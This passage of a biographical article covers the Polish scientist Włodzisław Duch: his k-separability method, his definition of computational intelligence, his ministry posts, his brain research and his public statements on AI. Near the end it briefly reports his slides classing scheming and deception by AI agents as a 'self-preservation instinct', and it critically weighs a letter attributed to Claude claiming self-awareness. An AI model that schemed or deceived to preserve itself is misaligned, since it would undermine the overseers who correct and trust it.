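fall into *k* intervals, each containing a single class. Data that one cut can divide are 2-separable. Two-bit parity, usually called XOR, is 3-separable. The smallest possible *k* measures how hard the problem is.

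With enough cuts, though, almost any data set is separable, because each point can have its own interval. The method is only worth using if there are few intervals and each contains many points. So Duch (2018), in *Separability is not the best goal for machine learning*, advises accepting a slightly larger *k* when the smallest one would produce tiny groups or narrow gaps.

### Why more intervals make learning easier

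The output unit of an ordinary network separates the data with a single boundary, so the earlier layers have to rearrange the data until each class lies on its own side. For parity, this takes roughly as many hidden units as there are bits, each with its own set of weights. A network for ten bits with ten hidden units and one output unit has 121 adjustable parameters, while Duch's solution has 20 (ten weights and ten thresholds).

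The hidden units may also separate the classes in a way that the output unit cannot use. Duch gives an example with a noisy version of XOR, in which each corner of the square becomes a cloud of points. He trained a network with two Gaussian units, and their outputs formed three clean clusters. Giving each held-out case the class of its nearest neighbour among those outputs was 100 per cent accurate in cross-validation. The network's own output, limited to one cut, was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

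Training needs a change too, because the data label a string as even without specifying which of the even intervals it should go to. Duch's program tries several random directions, keeps the one that gives the fewest clusters, and uses the cluster centres *t* as targets. It then reduces the error

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\mathbf{X}}\left(y(\mathbf{X}) - t_{j(\mathbf{X})}\right)^2,$$

where *j*(**X**) picks the nearest centre of the correct class. Each case therefore moves towards the closest suitable cluster instead of towards one fixed value for its whole class. In the network version, a window made of two S-curves, as in Feature Space Mapping, responds only to the middle interval. Each further interval costs one more unit.

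That k-separable learning is easier in general is a conjecture. Duch calls it "rather obvious" and does not prove it. Someone still has to find the direction, and for parity the symmetry of the problem gives it away. To see how far one direction can go in less convenient cases, he worked through the Boolean functions, the rules that assign yes or no to every string of a given length. He searched for the best direction for each:

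| Intervals needed | 3-bit functions (256) | 4-bit functions (65,536) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always yes or always no) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 102 | 1,880 (under 3%) |
| 3 | 126 | about 22% |
| 4 | 26 | about 45% |
| 5 | none | about 29% |
| 6 | none | about 188 functions |

A single cut separates the two classes for less than 3 per cent of the four-bit functions, while dividing one well-chosen direction into at most six intervals separates them for every function. Duch had suspected that *n* + 1 intervals would always be enough. The functions in the last row are exceptions, because with five intervals his search put strings of opposite classes on the same point.

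A random direction does far worse. For four bits, it most often produces 8 or 9 intervals for 16 strings, which is close to memorising them one by one. The benefit therefore depends on the search, which soon takes a lot of computation. Duch stopped at four bits, and there are more than four billion functions of five bits.

### Tests and uptake

In the abstract of the 2006 paper, Duch wrote that projection with k-separability "seems to be sufficient" for problems such as parity. He then worked with Marek Grochowski, a colleague in Toruń, on programs that could learn such problems from examples. Their paper *Learning highly non-separable Boolean functions using Constructive Feedforward Neural Network* describes a network that adds units as it learns and uses windows to pick out intervals. They reported "quite good results" on Boolean problems with little computing time. Their 2008 paper *A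 Comparison of Methods for Learning of Highly Non-Separable Problems* compares an algorithm called c3sep with several other methods that build a network step by step. The tests were parity, the three Monks problems (artificial puzzles with a known logical rule) and a few standard data sets. The c3sep algorithm found simple and accurate solutions even in very complex cases.

Parity favours the method because it has exactly the alternating structure that the method searches for. It is also unusually hard for competing methods. Changing any one bit changes the class, so a program that classifies a string by its closest neighbours will be wrong every time. Success on parity is therefore weak evidence about performance on photographs or speech, where similar inputs usually belong to the same class.

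By 2018 deep learning, which stacks many layers of units, dominated the field, and Duch restated his case more strongly. He wrote in the new abstract that the method "is sufficient" for parity and can replace many of the layers that deep networks need. He reports no experiment with a deep network to support this, and he lists the use of k-separability in deep architectures among the open questions. He also writes that no existing system routinely copes with difficult Boolean functions, although well before 2018 other researchers had trained a network with a single hidden layer on 12-bit parity, and it had learned a kind of checksum by itself.

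Few people outside Toruń took up the idea. The follow-up papers in Duch's list run from 2007 to 2011, and Grochowski co-wrote nearly all of them. The outside application that Duch cites in 2018 is a recommender system, which predicts what users will like from other users' ratings. Alexandridis, Siolas and Stafylopatis described it in 2010 and 2012. This work also had ties to Duch, since Stafylopatis had edited the ICANN 2006 proceedings with him and the 2010 paper appeared in another ICANN volume that Duch co-edited. Deep learning researchers, meanwhile, kept the old goal of separable classes and reached it by adding layers.

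### A field defined by its problems

Computational intelligence is the collective name for neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary algorithms (which improve candidate solutions by mutation and selection). In 2007 Duch and Jacek Mańdziuk, of Warsaw University of Technology, edited a book on the challenges facing the field. In the book's opening chapter, *What Is Computational Intelligence and Where Is It Going?*, Duch (2007) asked what the name meant.

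Duch went through the journals and textbooks with "computational intelligence" in their titles and found no agreement on what the field was. The oldest journal, founded in 1984, published ordinary artificial intelligence research. Some textbooks defined the field by a list of methods, but even the longest list left out techniques that were common at conferences. He concluded that computational intelligence was "more a bag of tricks than a solid branch of science".

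In the early 1990s James Bezdek, a specialist in pattern recognition, had defined a system as computationally intelligent if it deals only with numerical data, has a component that recognises patterns, and does not use knowledge in the way AI programs do. This definition includes a network that learns to read handwritten digits from the brightness of pixels, but excludes a medical program built on rules supplied by doctors. Duch saw no good reason to exclude reasoning. He also objected to defining the field by its methods, which excluded chess programs because they worked by searching through moves, even though they already played better than any human.

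His alternative starts from a comparison with physics, which is defined by its study of nature rather than by its instruments. Computational intelligence, he proposed, is the science "studying problems for which there are no effective computational algorithms". Some problems fit this description because nobody can write down the steps for solving them, as with understanding a sentence or making sense of a visual scene. Others have a known procedure that takes too long to be practical, such as finding the shortest delivery route, where the number of possible routes grows very quickly as stops are added. Under this definition, the field can use any method that helps, whether or not it imitates biology.

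The proposal also reversed the usual relation between computational intelligence and artificial intelligence. For Duch, AI is the part of computational intelligence that deals with reasoning, planning and language, while the rest of the field works on perception and control. Bezdek, by contrast, wrote in Systems, Man & Cybernetics (2016) that he had considered computational intelligence a subset of AI in 1992 and still did. In his scheme, adding pieces of human knowledge to computational intelligence produces AI.

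One objection to Duch's definition is that it is too broad. It covers all of AI and much of operational research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. It also became broader between the preprint, *What is Computational Intelligence and what could it become?*, which describes the field as a branch of computer science, and the published chapter, which describes it as a branch of science. Duch also uses his central term, "non-algorithmizable", loosely. He applies it to all these problems, although the delivery problem can be solved by a hopelessly slow algorithm.

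Duch admits that the definition is "quite broad", but replies that sciences overlap anyway, and that some problems will interest mainly his own community and others mainly its neighbours. He excludes only problems with straightforward numerical solutions. Specialists tended to use their own tools, such as evolutionary algorithms for optimisation, even where other methods had well-proven convergence, and he argues that a field organised around problems would have to compare them all. This is a good argument for open competition between methods, but the definition itself is less successful, because it would not help a journal editor decide which papers to reject.

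Duch suggested several problems around which the field could be organised. One was to build an artificial rat able to survive in a hostile environment, a goal that a panel in Anchorage had agreed on in 1998. Another was meta-learning, in which a program finds suitable methods for each new set of data by itself. He later co-edited a book on the subject, in 2011. He also imagined a superintelligence that would watch over people's health from birth and guide their development, though he acknowledged that this might seem "a dangerous utopia".

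In 2010 Magdalena, in *What is Soft Computing?*, quoted Duch's definition and found it close to descriptions of soft computing, Lotfi Zadeh's name for methods that accept some imprecision in return for a workable answer. Magdalena saw no significant difference between soft computing and computational intelligence. He had also searched a database of publications in December 2008 and found that about 90 per cent of the papers on computational intelligence mentioned fuzzy, neural, evolutionary or probabilistic methods, leaving aside 2007, which one large conference distorted. Most of those papers were older than Duch's proposal, so the figure is evidence of the habit he wanted to change but not of the proposal's effect. Bezdek's article in *Systems, Man & Cybernetics*, published nine years after the proposal, is better evidence of that effect. He observed that the field's main professional society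 still treated neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary computation as its cornerstones. He considered the question of whether AI includes computational intelligence or the reverse "pretty moot".

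## Public office, brain research and current roles, 2012–2026

Duch became vice-rector for research and computing at Nicolaus Copernicus University in September 2012, having run the university's computing once before. On 22 April 2014, less than halfway through the usual four-year term, he joined the Ministry of Science and Higher Education in Warsaw as an undersecretary of state, in effect a deputy minister. According to his CV, he remained vice-rector until May. He left the ministry on 30 November 2015, two weeks after a new government took office.

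### Deputy minister of science

His first duties covered much of Polish research funding. According to *Włodzisław Duch*, a biography from the time of his appointment, he was to oversee POL-on, the national system to which universities and institutes report data on their staff, students and research. He was also to handle investment in large research facilities and institutions' applications for their basic funding. He would supervise the two main funders on the minister's behalf. These were the National Science Centre, which funds basic research, and the National Centre for Research and Development, which funds applied work.

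Ten months later his duties looked different. In the Ministerstwo Nauki i Szkolnictwa Wyższego's *Zarządzenie Ministra Nauki i Szkolnictwa Wyższego* (2015), an order of 18 February 2015, the minister, Lena Kolarska-Bobińska, divided the work among her three deputies:

| Area | At his appointment, 2014 | Order of February 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| POL-on and computing in science | Duch | Duch |
| The state's information processing institute and academic computer network | Duch | Duch |
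| The two main research funders | Duch | Marek Ratajczak |
| Large research facilities, basic funding of institutions | Duch | not among Duch's duties |
| Scholarships for outstanding students and young researchers, student loans | not mentioned | Duch |
| Protection of animals used in research | not mentioned | Duch |

The 2015 order also put Duch in charge of the ministry's defence tasks and its part in offset agreements, under which foreign arms suppliers invest in the country that buys from them. The minister kept responsibility for the European Union's research programmes herself, although Duch had assessed proposals for them since 2000.

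The Polish Academy of Sciences' 2026 biography of Duch describes him as the deputy minister "responsible for science in Poland". That fits his duties in 2014 much better than those in 2015, when Ratajczak, the senior deputy, oversaw the science budget and both funders. The change may have come early in Duch's term, because the February order replaced one from 12 May 2014, three weeks after he started.

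Under the order, deputies could decide in the minister's name on anything except strategic questions, though formal administrative decisions needed a separate authorisation. The order does not record which decisions Duch actually made. His duties included acting as the ministry's contact with the board of the Polish-U.S. Fulbright Commission, which runs academic exchanges between the two countries. This led to his chairing the board from June 2015 until the day he left the ministry. In January 2026 he was again working on research facilities, as an outside expert assessing applications for the ministry's official map of strategic research infrastructure.

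### The Neurocognitive Laboratory

Duch has headed the university's Neurocognitive Laboratory since 2013, including during his time in Warsaw. The laboratory began in the Interdisciplinary Centre for Modern Technologies. The title slide of his May 2026 lecture, *AI in Science, Medicine and Society* (Duch, 2026), lists it under the university's Institute of Advanced Studies.

The laboratory's first large project, NeuroPerKog, ran from 2013 to 2020 with Duch as principal investigator and about $1 million from the National Science Centre. It studied how phonematic hearing and working memory develop in infants and children. Phonematic hearing is the ability to tell apart the sounds that distinguish words, such as *b* and *p*. Working memory holds information for a few seconds while it is being used. To learn a new word, a child has to hear its sounds correctly and retain them long enough to connect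 them with an object. The Centre awarded the grant before Duch moved to the ministry, where his first duties included supervising the Centre.

Duch led a ministry-funded project on autism from 2010 to 2012. He was co-principal investigator of a third project, on the sources of the brain's cognitive activity, which ran from 2017 to 2025 with more than €1 million in funding. His partners were the Nencki Institute and the World Hearing Center.

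The published work is broader than the titles of these grants. Neurotree's *Wlodzislaw Duch, Ph.D., D.Sc* (undated), a page in an online database of researchers, lists papers on how early deafness changes the connections between brain regions, and on whether patterns in the brain's resting electrical activity can explain differences in intelligence. Marek Grochowski, who had worked with Duch on k-separability, co-wrote the second. A 2021 paper proposed a sham version of training in which people watch their own heart rhythm and learn to influence it, so that researchers could separate the effect of the exercise from the effect of expecting it to help. None of the listed papers has infants in its title, but the list stops in 2021 and a program matched the papers to Duch, so we can infer little from this about what NeuroPerKog produced.

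### Brain networks and memory training

The best-known paper from this period is *Dynamic reconfiguration of functional brain networks during working memory training*, which Karolina Finc, Kamil Bonna and five colleagues, including Duch, published in *Nature Communications* in 2020. They studied how brain networks reorganise while people practise a working-memory task.

A functional network is a map of which parts of the brain are active together, whether or not nerve fibres join them directly. Researchers usually divide the brain into regions, record each region's activity over several minutes, calculate how closely each pair's signals rise and fall together, and link the strongly related pairs. A program then sorts the regions into modules, groups with many links inside them and few to the outside. Researchers repeat the calculation over successive short periods to see whether regions stay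 in their modules or move between them. This movement is the "dynamic reconfiguration" of the title.

Maps of this kind need careful reading because two regions can be active together when one drives the other or when a third drives both. A network may also change during training, for instance because people become less anxious about the task, without causing the improvement in memory.

Finc, Bonna, Duch and Simone Kühn had already worked together on a 2017 paper about how the brain network changes as a task gets harder. Studying training is different because the task can stay the same while the person gets better at it.

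Duch was sixth of seven authors on the 2020 paper. Neuroscience papers normally list the person who did most of the work first and the senior researcher, here Danielle Bassett, last, so the order suggests that Finc led the study and Duch played a supporting part. He was also a middle author on the deafness and intelligence papers. The papers from these years that list him first are usually about computer models. In 2019 and 2020, for example, he and Dariusz Mikołajewski modelled the brain stem and what happens to it in disorders of consciousness.

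The journal published an author correction to the 2020 paper later that year. The paper received a distinction in the Jerzy Konorski competition for the best neurobiological study carried out in Poland, organised by the Polish Neuroscience Society and the Polish Academy of Sciences' Committee of Neurobiology. Duch has belonged to that committee since 2007 and has reviewed for the prize, although his CV does not give the years. The distinction is a sign of esteem among Polish neuroscientists, but it came from a circle in which he was well known.

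### Posts and honours in 2026

Besides the laboratory, Duch has led the Neuroinformatics and Artificial Intelligence group since 2020. The group belongs to one of the university's centres of excellence, and its grant ends in 2026. He also takes part in two new university projects for 2026–29. Jacek Matulewski directs "Thoughtful Heart 4.0", on a holistic approach to the health crisis. Jarosław Meller, Duch's co-author since the 1990s, directs AI4MEDICINE, which applies machine learning to biomedical data.

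It is unclear whether Duch still heads the Department of Informatics. His CV of January 2026 lists him as its head. The Polish Academy of Sciences' biography, prepared for a lecture two months later, describes him as a member of the department's staff but as head of the laboratory and of the AI group. This wording suggests that he may no longer head the department, although the biography may simply omit that role. The lecture slides of December 2025 and May 2026 give the department only as his address.

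Duch's most significant honours came from colleagues in his own field. He served two terms as president of the European Neural Network Society and was elected to the College of Fellows of the International Neural Network Society in 2013. He had already sat on the international society's board of governors in 2003.

Four other fellowships are recent:

| Organisation | Fellow since |
|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association | 2022 |
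| International Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | 2024 |
| World Academy of Artificial Consciousness | 2025 |
| International Academy of Artificial Intelligence Sciences | 2026 |

Duch writes that the Industry Alliance elected him, but for the other three fellowships he gives only a year. The value of a fellowship depends on how its fellows are selected, so a reader who doesn't know who chooses them, from how many candidates and on what grounds has no basis for treating these four as equal to the 2013 election. His Life Senior Membership of the IEEE, the large engineers' association, is a different kind of title. Senior membership recognises professional experience, and "Life" reflects age and years of membership. The IEEE's selective honour is the separate grade of Fellow.

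He also sits on the editorial boards of journals including *Cognitive Neurodynamics* (since 2006) and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* (since 2008). His advisory posts include seats on the scientific councils of the Global Artificial Intelligence Alliance and the European Quantum Intelligence Foundation. He lists himself as a nominator for the Nobel Prize in Physics, a role the Nobel committee offers to thousands of academics.

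### A public voice on AI

Duch has written for the general public since the early 1980s and puts the number of his popular articles at over 300. Recently AI has been his main subject. The Polish Academy of Sciences' magazine *Academia* ran an article that Duch (2025) titled *AI – High Time for a Wake-Up Call!*

On 30 November 2026 Duch appeared in a debate with the AI specialist Remigiusz Kinas on *Teraz WP*, a programme of the Polish news portal Wirtualna Polska. The host, Patrycjusz Wyżga, asked whether AI was now exceeding the limits of the human mind. WP Tech's *Przekracza granice ludzkiego umysłu?* (2026) reports that Duch replied it had already done so in the days of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. He said that chess was once the measure of intelligence, and that Kasparov "lost to a machine that was slower than my phone".

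The answer follows from his 2007 definition of computational intelligence as the science of problems without effective algorithms. In *Artificial intelligence and the future of science*, the slides of a lecture in Warsaw on 15 December, Duch (2025) extends this to define intelligence itself as the ability to solve such problems. By that definition, a machine that beats the champion is more intelligent at chess, however it finds its moves. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory is just as good a reason to conclude that chess had been a poor measure of intelligence. Duch was asked about the human mind, but his reply covers only one of its abilities and does not consider this possibility.

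According to the programme's introduction, WP Tech's *AI poza granicami ludzkiego umysłu. Debata "Teraz WP"* (2026), AI helps to solve long-standing mathematical problems and design new drugs, yet the same models can fail at trivial logic tasks. WP Tech gives no examples, so it is hard to judge how serious these failures are. Duch had already replied to this kind of criticism in his Warsaw slides, where he wrote that AI "cannot always be perfect, but it can be better than humans". He is right that a silly mistake elsewhere does not undo a correct proof. The mistakes matter more when nobody can check the answer, because a user who has seen the model succeed at something hard will tend to trust it with easier tasks.

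In the same lecture he asked whether people should be more afraid that AI will turn against them, or that they will turn against AI and "others will enslave us". He listed many familiar risks, including disinformation, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and the weakening of people's thinking skills. He closed by warning that "human megalomania is dangerous", because human cognition is far more limited than that of AI systems.

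Part of the evidence he cited was a 2024 trial with 50 doctors by Goh and fifteen co-authors. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74 per cent for doctors working without the language model GPT-4, 76 per cent for those who could use it, and 92 per cent for the model alone. The doctors may have gained so little from the model because they overruled good advice, though they may also have been unsure how to use it.

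The trial supports his worry about human overconfidence, but it is not evidence about whether an AI system might act against its users. Elsewhere in the slides, Duch lists scheming and deception by AI agents under "self-preservation instinct", one of several mind-like features alongside introspection and personality. He leaves them out of his list of ethical problems, which suggests that keeping AI under control is not his main concern.

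He stated his views on machine minds most plainly in a lecture for the Polish Academy of Sciences on 16 March 2026. In the abstract of *Czego możemy się nauczyć o mózgu z modeli AI*, Duch (2026) writes that systems capable of introspection are becoming intelligent digital forms of being. His main reason is that the brain, though perhaps the most complex structure in the known universe, needs this complexity to keep a body alive and not to produce a mind. Programs without such complexity have beaten people at chess and go, and have since mastered language well enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He adds that the largest models, like people, make mistakes, invent things and have prejudices.

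Introspection matters so much to Duch because of how he defines consciousness. His slides for a conference later in December, *Digital Intelligent Conscious Beings* (Duch, 2025), start from John Locke's 1689 definition, "the perception of what passes in a Man's own mind". A system that can perceive its own internal states is conscious under this definition.

The argument from complexity shows that many tasks once thought to require a brain can be done without one. Concluding that a system has a mind because it can do them is a further step, much like the one Duch took in 1996 when he identified stable patterns of brain activity with experiences. The evidence for introspection is also weaker than he suggests. His Warsaw slides quote a letter attributed to Claude, Anthropic's language model, describing a growing sense of self-awareness. A model trained on human writing could produce such a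 letter without perceiving anything in itself. Checking a model's reports against measurements of its internal states would be a better test. Duch himself gives a reason for caution in the March abstract, where he writes that the personalities of these models reflect the minds of the people who talk to them. A model may therefore describe itself as conscious because its user hopes it is.
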